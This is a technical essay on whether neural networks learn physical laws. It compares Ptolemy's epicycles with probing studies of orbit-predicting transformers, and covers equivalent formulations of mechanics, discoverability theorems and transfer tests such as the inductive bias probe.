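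This procedure works for almost any closed path. Suppose a planet moved around a square at constant speed. Start with a circle of radius 1, then add epicycles of radius 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on, which turn three, five, seven and so on times as fast, alternately backwards and forwards. With enough epicycles, the path gets as close to a square as one likes. One animation uses 1,000 epicycles to trace the cartoon character Homer Simpson. A close fit with many circles is therefore no evidence that any motion in the sky is circular.

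### An ellipse from two circles

Real planetary orbits need very few circles because they are nearly circular. Put the sun at the origin, and let $a$ be the orbit's semi-major axis and $e$ its eccentricity. Let $M$ be an angle that grows evenly with time, starting from 0 when the planet is closest to the sun. The exact position is

$$x = a(\cos E - e), \qquad y = a\sqrt{1-e^2}\,\sin E, \qquad M = E - e\sin E$$

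where $E$ is an auxiliary angle. When $e$ is small, $E$ is close to $M + e\sin M$. Substituting this and dropping terms in $e^2$ and smaller gives

$$z = a\left(e^{iM} + \frac{e}{2}\,e^{2iM} - \frac{3e}{2}\right)$$

The first term is a deferent of radius $a$, and the second is an epicycle that turns twice as fast. The last term moves the deferent's centre away from the sun.

For Mars, $a$ is 228 million kilometres and $e$ is 0.093. The epicycle then has a radius of 10.6 million kilometres, and the centre moves by 31.8 million. Each part of the formula removes most of the remaining error:

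| Model of Mars's orbit | Largest error in position (% of $a$) | Largest error in direction from the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Circle centred on the sun | 18.6 | 10.7° |
| Circle with its centre moved | 4.8 | 2.7° |
| The same circle with an epicycle | 0.9 | 0.16° |

Shrinking the deferent slightly and adding two tiny circles reduces the error in position to below 0.1 per cent of $a$.

Ptolemy's equant produces the same formula. Working in units of $a$, put the deferent's centre at $-e$ and the equant at $-2e$, with the sun in the role that Ptolemy gave the Earth. A body on the deferent, at angle $M$ as seen from the equant, is at a distance of about $1 + e\cos M$ from the equant. Its position is therefore

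$$z = -2e + (1 + e\cos M)\,e^{iM}$$

which multiplies out to the three terms above. For Mars, the direction from the sun is never wrong by more than about 0.15 degrees. Ptolemy had no ellipse, but his construction contained the first terms of its series. Giovanni Gallavotti, in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, writes that Kepler recognised what astronomers had been painfully constructing one coefficient at a time, which was the Fourier series of motion on an ellipse.

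The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ptolemy* (2008) explains that an off-centre circle gives the same motion as a centred circle with a suitable epicycle. Two astronomers could therefore agree on every position of the sun while using different arrangements of circles.

### What the circles leave out

Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its semi-major axis. Ptolemy's model cannot express this law, because it has no common scale. Every deferent in his main work, the *Almagest*, measures 60 units by convention, and the model for one planet puts no constraint on the model for another. Copernicus's system does have a common scale, since every outer planet's epicycle is the same orbit, the Earth's. Applying this idea to Ptolemy's own numbers recovers the law quite well:

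| Planet | Epicycle, with a deferent of 60 | Size of orbit (Earth's = 1) | Period from the third law (years) | True period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 39.5 | 1.52 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 5.22 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 9.23 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The relation between the planets' periods and the sizes of their orbits was implicit in the *Almagest*'s numbers, but Ptolemy's model did not require it and would have worked just as well for a Saturn with a period of five years. A network could likewise make accurate predictions for each system it has seen without learning any relation between the systems.

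Circles fitted to known planets also give no prediction for a new one. An astronomer who discovered a comet would have to follow it for much of its orbit before fitting any circles, whereas Newton's law needs only its position and velocity. If something disturbed a planet, the old circles would keep predicting the old orbit, as they would for the kicked planet considered earlier. Real planets disturb one another all the time, and Brian Koberlein points out that an ellipse is exact only for a single planet. Astronomers can always add circles to match a disturbance after observing it, but with Newton's law they could also infer its cause. From irregularities in the motion of Uranus, they calculated the position of an unknown planet, Neptune, to within about a degree.

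### The size of the Moon

A model can predict one quantity well and get another badly wrong. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon is a classic example. According to the history *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, his predecessor Hipparchus's one-epicycle model worked at full and new moon but not in between. The Moon runs up to about 5 degrees ahead of or behind its average position at full moon, and up to about 7.7 degrees at half moon. Ptolemy needed the epicycle to look bigger from Earth at half moon, so he added a mechanism that pulls its centre closer, from 60 units away to about 39.

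This improved the predicted directions but made the distances badly wrong. The historian Carman reports that Ptolemy's greatest distance for the Moon was 64 1/6 Earth radii. The smallest distance that follows from the same model is about 33.6. If the model were right, the Moon would sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times. Its real distance varies only between about 56 and 64 Earth radii, which changes its apparent width by about 14 per cent.

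In the 1460s the German astronomer Regiomontanus objected that nobody sees the fourfold change in the Moon's apparent area that Ptolemy's theory implies. He made the same objection about Mars, whose apparent area should vary 51-fold, but Ptolemy was right about Mars. Its distance from the Earth does vary about sevenfold, and its disc is too small for the naked eye to measure. Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars matched the Earth's orbit, so its distances were right up to a common scale. His mechanism for the Moon matched nothing physical, so it failed for quantities other than direction.

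Researchers can use the same test on a network. If it was trained only to predict directions, they can check whether its internal distances are also correct, or briefly retrain it to output distances.

### Why the tokens made a poor map

Liu and colleagues looked for the variables a network uses to predict orbits accurately. They started with the network of Vafa and colleagues, which predicted positions well but failed when retrained to predict forces. Liu and colleagues identified three causes, the first of which concerns how the network receives a position.

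Vafa and colleagues divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, much as a language model does with words. The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random. Neighbouring bins are therefore initially no more alike than any other two, and the network must learn from data which bins are close together.

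Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its trained embedding, and got an $R^2$ of about 0.86 for both $x$ and $y$. Since the bins cover 100 units evenly, this implies a typical error of about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. A circular orbit viewed through the probes became four blurred clouds, one for each quadrant, and the order within each cloud was mostly lost.

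They then studied a simpler problem, a point oscillating along a line, to see what produces a good map. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the shortfall from a perfect score followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

so doubling the number of bins requires a little more than twice the data to keep the map equally good. Longer embeddings hardly helped beyond about eight numbers. Using fewer bins helped most, but very few bins make the predictions coarse.

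Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network cannot compute the pull of gravity without the distance. This is too strong. The network predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, so it could tell nearby bins apart. It could also store the square of a coordinate in each embedding and add the two squares to get the squared distance, without a linear map. The low score is good evidence that tokens made the geometry harder to learn, but it does not prove the network lacked the geometry.

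### Noise and the length of the record

An alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, which makes the map perfect from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found the reason by giving such a network the first 50 positions of an orbit and having it generate the next 50, feeding each prediction back in as input. Small errors grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. With tokens, every prediction must be one of a finite set of positions, which limits how far errors can grow.

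Their remedy was to add random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the correct answer clean:

$$L = \sum_i \left|\,\mathbf r_{i+1} - f(\mathbf r_i + \sigma\boldsymbol\epsilon_i,\; \dots,\; \mathbf r_0 + \sigma\boldsymbol\epsilon_0)\right|^2$$

Here $f$ is the network, each $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is a random displacement, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The network learns to recover from flawed inputs, such as its own earlier predictions. Setting $\sigma = 0.1$ worked best. With the noise tuned, plain coordinates did better than tokens for every amount of training data, but without it they could do worse when the training set was large, as in Vafa and colleagues' experiment.

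Good predictions still did not bring out the force clearly. For that, Liu and colleagues had to change how many past positions the network receives. They probed for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse. These included the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun to the orbit's closest point and is longer for more stretched orbits. The best scores from any layer were as follows:

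| Quantity probed for | Network that receives 2 positions ($R^2$) | Network that receives 100 positions ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Dimensions of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with intermediate numbers of positions fell between these two. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long forecasts.

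The noise probably explains part of that advantage. If each coordinate has an error of 0.1, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart has an error of about 0.7 in each direction, compared with a speed of 1 for a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1. With a hundred positions, the network can average out most of this error. Training with noise therefore encourages the network to fit a curve to the whole record, which the shorter record then has to prevent.

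### Which variables does each network use?

The evidence for the two labels comes from linear probes, and both sets of quantities can be computed from the input. Since $GM$ is always 1, the force is $-\mathbf r/|\mathbf r|^3$, which depends only on the latest position, and the latest two positions determine the ellipse. The probe scores therefore show only which quantities training made easy to read linearly. Comparing the two networks is a useful partial control, because both receive the latest position but only one makes the force precisely readable. However, Liu and colleagues did not probe an untrained network or edit any activations.

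The score of 0.999 also does not establish that the readable force follows an inverse square at large distances. The pull in these data ranges from 0.08 to 100 and has a standard deviation of about 2, so the score corresponds to a typical error of about 0.065, almost as large as the pull at the outer edge of the range. The probe may be much more accurate there than on average, but a single overall score cannot show whether it is.

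The force at the latest position is also not always enough to predict the next one. The simplest Newtonian rule repeats the last displacement and adds the force times $0.2^2$. This is almost exact on a circle of radius 1. On the smallest and most stretched orbit in the data, however, the planet goes most of the way around the sun within two intervals. From its closest point, at $x = 0.1$, the rule predicts $x = -3.5$ for the next position, but the true value is $-0.29$. An accurate network that receives two positions must therefore do more than compute one force per step, and the probes do not identify what else it does.

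The Keplerian network is partly right. Under Newton's law, the ellipse's dimensions are conserved on an undisturbed orbit, and the semi-major axis gives the planet's energy. Every orbit in the training data is undisturbed. If the network calculates the planet's period from the size of the ellipse, it also contains Kepler's third law, which Ptolemy's circles lacked. But it could instead get the period directly from the record, since every record covers at least one lap.

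In their summary for non-specialists, Liu and colleagues write that this network's strategy "does not reflect the true physical mechanism". Liu takes a more favorable view in a February 2026 commentary, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, where he argues that several world models can predict equally well when the task is narrow. The second view fits the evidence better, because fitting an ellipse is a correct method for undisturbed orbits around a single sun, though its domain of validity is narrow.

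Editing the activations would show which quantities each network uses. For example, a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 might move 0.2 units in one time interval. A researcher could change the encoded orbit to an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1.5 and its closest point to the sun at the planet's current position. A network that uses the ellipse should then predict a movement of about 0.23 units, because a planet at that point of the larger orbit travels 15 per cent faster. A network that uses force and velocity should ignore this edit. If the researcher instead doubles the encoded force, the force-based network should predict a next position about 0.04 units closer to the sun, while the ellipse-based network's prediction should hardly change.

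The earlier test with two histories that end in the same state needs no edits, but the noise complicates it here because a network trained with noise can benefit from using older positions even if it also computes a force.

Changing the training data would show whether the preference for ellipses depends on the task. Liu suggests more varied tasks, because continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both chaotic motion and elliptical orbits. He proposes giving only some of the network's attention heads a short view of the past. He would rather not restrict the whole network to two positions, because some tasks, such as generating a long video, need a long memory. A direct experiment would add a second planet heavy enough to bend the first one's orbit. Continuing a fixed ellipse would then be less accurate, and researchers could see whether a network that still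 receives a hundred positions begins to encode the force more precisely.

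## Different but equivalent forms of the same law

A network's variables can differ from a textbook's without being wrong, because physicists write the same law in several forms. Ptolemy's circles predicted well but relied on quantities that do not exist. By contrast, the forms in this section predict exactly what Newton's laws predict in every state, even though they use quantities that look very different from positions and forces.

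### One oscillator in four forms

Take the body on a frictionless spring again, with a mass of 1. In Newton's form, with displacement $x$ and oscillation frequency $\omega$, the law is

$$\ddot x = -\omega^2 x$$

Joseph-Louis Lagrange's form starts from a single function, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. With $v$ for the velocity,

$$L = \tfrac12 v^2 - \tfrac12\omega^2x^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

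The left side of the rule is the acceleration and the right side is $-\omega^2x$, so Newton's equation follows. William Rowan Hamilton's form adds the two energies and replaces velocity with momentum $p$, which is mass times velocity:

$$H = \tfrac12 p^2 + \tfrac12\omega^2x^2, \qquad \dot x = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = p, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x} = -\omega^2 x$$

The fourth form changes the variables altogether. The action $I$ is the energy divided by $\omega$, and the angle $\theta$ records how far the body is through its cycle:

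$$x = \sqrt{2I/\omega}\,\sin\theta, \qquad p = \sqrt{2I\omega}\,\cos\theta$$

In these variables $H = \omega I$, and Hamilton's rules become

$$\dot I = 0, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega$$

So one number stays fixed and the other grows steadily. Here is a body with $\omega = 1$, released from rest at $x = 1$:

| Time | $x$ | $p$ | $I$ | $\theta$ (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.57 |
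| 1 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.5 | 2.57 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.91 | 0.5 | 3.57 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −0.14 | 0.5 | 4.57 |

Planets have a similar description, in which the ellipse's dimensions stay fixed while an angle grows evenly with time.

Suppose a network converts its input to $I$ and $\theta$, adds 1 to $\theta$ at each step, and converts back to a position in its last layers. A researcher uses a linear probe to look for position and velocity in the middle layers. If all angles from 0 to $2\pi$ are equally common, the best linear function of $I$ and $\theta$ reaches an $R^2$ of at most 0.61 for position and 0 for velocity. If the network stores the sine and cosine of the angle, a linear probe does better, but it cannot multiply the sine by the amplitude, so its $R^2$ is only 0.75 when amplitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researcher might conclude that the network tracks the body poorly,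 although it represents the state exactly. A nonlinear probe could recover the position, but the probe itself might be doing the multiplication.

### When two laws are the same

To compare a network with a law without assuming the variables, let $z$ be the network's internal state at one time step and let $g$ be the function that produces its internal state one step later. Let $f$ be the physical step map. The two match if there is an invertible map $h$, from the network's states to physical states, such that

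$$h(g(z)) = f(h(z)) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Stepping and then mapping has to give the same result as mapping and then stepping. For the oscillator, $h$ is the pair of formulas for $x$ and $p$. From $(I, \theta) = (0.5, 1.57)$, the network steps to $(0.5, 2.57)$, which $h$ turns into $(0.54, -0.84)$. Going the other way, $h$ gives $(1, 0)$, and the spring carries that to $(0.54, -0.84)$ as well. If the equation holds for one step everywhere, it holds for any number of steps. (The one exception here is a body at rest, which has no angle.)

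The definition requires $h$ to be invertible because otherwise $h$ could send every internal state to the body at rest, and both sides of the equation would always agree. Invertibility also rules out some plausible choices of state variables. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, suggest that a pendulum's kinetic and potential energies could replace its angle and angular velocity. At a given angle and speed, these energies are the same whether the pendulum is swinging outward or back, but the kinetic energy then falls in the first case and rises in the second. The two energies therefore do not determine what happens next, so they do not form a state.

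A real network has thousands of activations, so $h$ can be invertible only on the activation patterns that the network produces. If the network stores surplus information, such as old positions, several internal states will correspond to one physical state. The researcher can then require only that $h$ reach every physical state in the range.

### Why the map needs limits

If $h$ can be any invertible function, unrelated laws can count as equivalent. For example, neither the spring, stepped by 1 radian at a time, nor a body drifting through empty space at constant speed ever returns exactly to an earlier state, so each trajectory is an endless list of different states. An $h$ that pairs the spring's trajectories one-to-one with the drifting body's and matches their states in order satisfies the equation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem on unrestricted maps shows that the same problem arises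 inside networks.

Requiring $h$ to be continuous, so that nearby states map to nearby states, rules out this example, because the spring keeps returning close to where it started and the drifting body never does. But continuity is still too weak, because it allows different rates of cooling to count as the same law. For example, one cup of coffee may lose half its excess temperature in each step and another seven-eighths. If $h$ cubes the excess, it maps the first cup's law to the second's, because halving a number divides its cube by eight.

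The network's outputs give a better restriction on $h$. If a network outputs temperatures in degrees, $h$ must agree with those outputs and cannot cube them. As with a probe, the researcher should also keep $h$ simple and check it on new trajectories. Even then, a large enough table of next states would satisfy the equation. The definition covers whether a network computes the right step map, in whatever variables, but not how it does so.

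### Tests that do not depend on the variables

A researcher doesn't need $h$ to compare predicted with true positions or to disturb the system. Suppose a kick raises the momentum of the body at $x = 1$ from 0 to 1. Newton's form gives a position of 1.38 one time unit later. In the other form, the kick raises $I$ from 0.5 to 1 and moves $\theta$ back from 90 to 45 degrees. The position one time unit later is again 1.38, which a researcher can check without knowing which calculation produced it.

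Transfer tests are also nearly neutral between equivalent forms of a law. A retrained network's answers can be scored in physical units whatever variables it uses internally, but the number of examples it needs will depend on those variables. For a harmonic oscillator, for example, energy is $\omega I$ in action-angle variables and a sum of two squares in position and momentum. Probes and edits, by contrast, require the researcher to guess which variable to look for.

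Any continuous invertible map $h$ preserves some properties of the motion, including the number of variables needed to fix the state and the period of a swing. A spring has the same period at every amplitude and a pendulum does not, so no such map can turn the spring's motion into the pendulum's.

### One theory or two?

Philosophers of physics disagree about whether Lagrange's and Hamilton's forms are the same theory. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that they are not, because they give the space of possible states different structure. On her account, Lagrange's space of positions and velocities has a measure of distance, while Hamilton's space of positions and momenta needs only a measure of area. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, writes more cautiously that the differences may be significant enough to make them distinct theories.

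According to Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala, North favours Hamilton's form because it needs less mathematical structure. Others favour Lagrange's, and a third group holds that the two are equivalent within a limited domain. Swanson and Halvorson (2012), in *On North's "The Structure of Physics"*, raise difficulties for her argument and for the general project of minimising structure.

Bradley (2025) recounts that Barrett made the equivalence view precise in 2019 by showing that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are categorically equivalent under a certain characterisation of their structure. Roughly, this means that the models of each theory, and the relations among them, can be translated into the other without loss. The proof covers only "hyperregular" models, in which velocities and momenta determine each other. These include the oscillator but not gauge theories such as electromagnetism,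 whose variables contain redundancy. Bradley argues that the equivalence extends to gauge theories in a precise sense.

Two networks trained on springs carrying different masses might store different quantities, one velocity and the other momentum. Barrett's side of the dispute would accept multiplying by the mass as an $h$ and conclude that the networks have learned the same law. North could reply that both predict correctly but that their laws, taken literally, describe worlds with different structure. A probe might show which quantity each network stores, but it could not show that a network treats its states as having areas without distances, and it is hard to see what would. The dispute seems to be about what a law implies about the world, and both sides could agree that each network had learned a law.

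### Variables found from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to find out which variables a network would use if nobody specified any. They collected videos of nine systems, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), a lava lamp and a fire, and trained a network to predict the next two frames from the current two. They then estimated how many variables were needed to describe the network's activations. If a cloud of points fills $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a small distance $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^d$, so $d$ can be estimated from the growth rate. A second network compressed the activations into that many numbers.

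Columbia Engineering (2022) reports an estimate of 4.7 for the rigid double pendulum, whose state is two angles and two angular velocities. Because positions and velocities come in pairs, Chen, Huang and colleagues round to the nearest even number, which gives 4. Ordinary rounding would have given 5, so the result depends partly on physics the researchers supplied.

Two of the four variables loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no match. "We don't yet understand the mathematical language it is speaking," Chen said. Each time the researchers restarted the program, it returned a different set of variables, but always the same number of them.

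The correlations may be weak simply because training did not reward the network for keeping the four quantities separate, and a variable that mixes all four will correlate well with none of them. When the researchers trained a small network to translate the four variables into the familiar ones, it recovered the angles to within about 10 degrees and the angular velocities to within 88 and 127 degrees per second. Four variables from a standard linear method did much worse, with angular velocity errors of at least 164 degrees per second. So an approximate $h$ exists, but the 10-degree errors suggest that the variables are also somewhat inexact. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later method that also requires the system to move smoothly in the new variables, which should make them easier to translate.

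### Do two networks find the same form?

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, gave a network a choice between formulations. For each physical system, the network learns a single function $S$ of position $x$ and velocity $y$. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration by weighting 172 terms built from $x$, $y$ and the derivatives of $S$. Hamilton's and Lagrange's recipes are both available:

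$$\dot y = -S_x \quad \text{(Hamilton)}, \qquad \dot y = S_{yy}^{-1}\left(S_x - S_{xy}\,y\right) \quad \text{(Lagrange)}$$

Subscripts mark derivatives, so $S_x$ is the slope of $S$ in the direction of $x$.

One such network, trained on the spring, predicted well but kept 42 significant weights, while the textbook law, $\dot y = -x$, has one term. When $S$ is quadratic, its second derivatives are constants, so $S_{xx}x$, $S_{yy}^{-1}x$ and many other terms are all multiples of $x$. Counting these equivalent terms separately badly overstates how complicated the learned law is. As the researchers added other systems, such as a pendulum and a gravitating body, many of these equivalences stopped holding and the number of significant terms fell.

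Fu and colleagues answer their title question with a qualified yes. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights on each system, reduced each network's final-layer activity to its main pattern, and found that these patterns correlated strongly across networks. But they note that for the simple systems the main pattern is mostly the true acceleration. Any two accurate networks must match on acceleration, so the correlation is weak evidence that they learned the same theory.

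They also tested whether $S$ resembles the sum of the kinetic and potential energies, as in Hamilton's form, or the difference, as in Lagrange's. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of networks learned something like the sum. On harder systems, most switched to the difference. The researchers acknowledge a mundane reason for the switch, which is that the data contained velocities and Hamilton's equations need momenta. For a body moving near the speed of light, momentum is no longer proportional to velocity, so Hamilton's equations cannot fit data given as velocities. The early preference for the sum is not very informative either, since on a spring $-S_x$ depends only on the potential energy and is unaffected by the sign of the kinetic part.

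What these networks learned depended heavily on the coordinates, and Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about networks with Hamilton's equations built in, in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. Such networks learn an energy function and derive the motion from its slopes, and they usually forecast better than networks that predict the rates of change directly. Gruver and colleagues found that at equal forecasting error they conserve the true energy no better than the others, which counts against the common explanation that they forecast better because they conserve energy. They conserve their own learned energy, which can be far from the true one even where its slopes are nearly right. A training penalty that pushed ordinary networks towards Hamiltonian structure gave no real benefit.

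Hamiltonian networks got most of their advantage from the assumption that position changes only through velocity, which leaves only the acceleration to learn. Ordinary networks with the same assumption matched them on many systems. A gap remained for chains of pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the one for the acceleration. The gap vanished for pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complicated. Equivalent forms of a law are therefore not equally easy to learn, and a network's success with one form is better evidence that its formula is short than that the form is more fundamental.

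*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. It measured how much the same inputs are close together in the last internal layers of two models. Among models that predict the energies of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one. Models that read molecules as strings of text aligned to some degree even with models that receive the atoms' 3D positions.

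Other results in the same work suggest that agreement between these models can come from shared training data or shared design as well as from shared physics, so it does not establish that they are approaching one true description of matter. On familiar kinds of material, models with different designs but the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same design and different data. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly while representing much the same information, and their representations grouped according to model design.

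### When the data allow only one law

Equivalent forms agree in every possible state. Rival laws may agree only in the states that someone happened to observe, and recent theorems say when data can eliminate them. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, call a law discoverable from some trajectories, within a given class of functions, if no other member of the class fits them. The oscillator in the table fails this test badly. It moves on the circle $x^2 + p^2 = 1$, so for any number $c$ the following law fits it perfectly:

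$$\dot x = p, \qquad \dot p = -x + c\,(x^2 + p^2 - 1)$$

A second trajectory on the circle $x^2 + p^2 = 4$ rules out this rival, but multiplying the extra term by $(x^2 + p^2 - 4)$ gives another that fits both trajectories. The same construction works for any finite number of trajectories. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that every system with a suitable conserved quantity has this problem if the class contains all analytic functions, meaning those described by a power series around each point.

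Chaotic systems can avoid this ambiguity because their trajectories wander so widely. The researchers prove that a single trajectory of the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic model, is enough to determine its equations uniquely among analytic functions. Their subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", overstates their results, because a damped oscillation that spirals inward to rest is also discoverable. So is the frictionless oscillator, if one knows a conservation law in advance and allows only a narrow class of laws.

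Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, varied one setting in a simple model of the atmosphere so that the same equations settled to a standstill, repeated a cycle or became chaotic. They ran two equation-finding programs, SINDy and PySR, on the results. Given enough noiseless data, both programs recovered the equations as well from a wide cycle as from chaos. Both did badly on data from a standstill, even when the list of candidate terms contained only the correct ones. When the researchers removed every correct term from SINDy's list, it still scored an $R^2$ of 1.00 on held-out data for two of the five trajectories on a small cycle.

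That equation is a different law that gives the same results on the cycle, and a trajectory started elsewhere would show the difference. Similarly, gravity and a spring can produce the same circular orbit. Gallo and colleagues calculate that on a nearly circular orbit, the information that distinguishes the two forces grows with the square of the variation in distance, so an orbit ten times closer to a circle needs about a hundred times as much data to tell them apart.

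Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, study networks whose parts are short formulas. If such a network can express at least one law that fits, then with complete and noiseless measurements it will recover the fitting law with the lowest training penalty. It recovers the unique true law only under an additional condition on the data. All of these results take the variables as given, so they show when data rule out rival laws but not whether a network has rewritten the true law in its own variables.

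### Recognising a law in unfamiliar form

A researcher faced with unfamiliar variables can start with the properties that a change of variables preserves. In the oscillator network, the researcher would see one number that stays constant during a run and another that rises by equal steps. Comparing runs would show that the constant number grows with the square of the amplitude, as energy does. These observations are enough to guess $h$, which can then be fitted on small swings and checked on large swings and after kicks.

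Translating a learned form of the law into a familiar one would be much harder for the double pendulum. Its motion is chaotic over much of its range, so there is no set of variables in which everything either stays fixed or grows steadily, and a learned form may have no short translation. In that case, a researcher can still test the network's predictions under many conditions and after disturbing the system, and the network may pass even if no one can say what its variables mean.

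Resemblance to other models is a poor substitute for such tests. Edamadaka and colleagues found that one model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but had representations unlike those of the other strong models. They concluded that it had learned a description that works only locally, citing a broader set of molecules on which a rival model did substantially better. Only the broader test supports this conclusion. If MACE-OFF had done equally well on it, its unusual representations would have been no evidence against it.

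## Transfer to new tasks

Someone who knows a law can use it on tasks they have never practised. For example, a student who can predict a planet's path might be asked how hard the sun pulls on it. If she knows that the pull weakens with the square of the distance, she needs only one measurement. A pull of 6 at distance 2 implies a pull of 1.5 at distance 4 and 24 at distance 1. A student who has only memorised paths needs measurements at many distances. Researchers can test a network in the same way, by retraining it on a few examples of a new task that depends on the law and checking its answers on the remaining cases. Describing the difference between Kepler and Newton, Keyon Vafa told MIT, "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

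### A theorem about adaptable agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that under certain assumptions, adaptability requires causal knowledge. An agent here is anything that makes a decision from what it observes, including a forecasting network. The agent's score depends on its decision and on an environment of causally linked variables. Its regret, $\delta$, is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule, such as setting a star's mass to 3 or adding 1 to it.

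If the agent has no regret after any local intervention or random mixture of them, then for almost all environments its decisions determine the causal model of every variable that affects its score. This model includes which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If the regret is at most a small $\delta > 0$, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and it may omit weak causal links.

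The proof relies on finding the points at which the best decision changes. Imagine an agent that bets on whether rain will wet a field and scores 1 for a correct bet. A researcher who doesn't know the chance of rain, $p$, tells the agent that with probability $q$ a cover will keep the field dry. The chance of a wet field is then $(1-q)p$, and an agent with no regret stops betting on a wet field when this falls below one half. If the agent switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. An agent with a regret of 0.05 might switch too early or too late, so the researcher's estimate of $p$ could be off by about 5 per cent.

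The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a weather forecast but not of a robot's movements. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, that the agent knows which change has occurred, and that it doesn't retrain. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper whose title states that extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

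The theorem requires an agent to handle changes to every variable, so it does not apply to a network that handles only heavier suns and larger orbits. In the theorem, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model. A lookup table with the right decision for every intervention would qualify, so the theorem does not imply that a network's activations represent velocities or forces.

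Transfer changes the score, which the theorem holds fixed. Richens and Everitt also show that, given the causal model, one can work out the best decision for any score that depends on the modelled variables, without more data. This means the causal model contains enough information, but it doesn't guarantee that brief retraining will use what a network already contains. A failed transfer test is evidence against the network only if retraining does use it.

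### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues treat a pretrained network as a learning procedure that turns a small dataset $D$ into a function $\hat m_D$. A proposed world model assigns every input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. They argue that if the network has learned that world model, the functions it tends to learn should depend on the input only through its state.

The simplest version has finitely many states. The researchers label each state 0 or 1 at random, retrain the network on a small sample of inputs with these labels, record its answers to other inputs, and repeat with new random labels. They then calculate two scores:

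$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb E\left[\mathbf 1(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb E\left[\mathbf 1(\hat m_D(X_i), \hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb E$ averages over pairs of inputs and over datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects state by giving the same answer to two inputs in the same state, such as two histories that leave a planet at the same place with the same velocity. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different states. Both scores are needed, because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner has a D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is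 uninformative.

In one test, the input was a list of moves along a row of five positions, and the state was the current position. Pretraining a transformer on such lists raised its R-IB, which measures how well it respects state, from 0.27 to 0.48. It lowered its D-IB, which measures how well it distinguishes states, from 0.74 to 0.68.

A planet's state varies continuously, so for orbits the researchers measure how well the answer to one input predicts the answer to another:

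$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h}\; \mathbb E_D\left[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\, \hat m_D(x_j)\big)\right]$$

In general, $h$ can be any function from a chosen family and $\ell$ any measure of error. For orbits, $h$ leaves the answer unchanged and $\ell$ is the squared difference, so $\hat I$ is high when two inputs get nearly the same answer after every retraining. The researchers also calculate $\hat I$ for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates from the state, it should treat two inputs alike whenever the oracle does.

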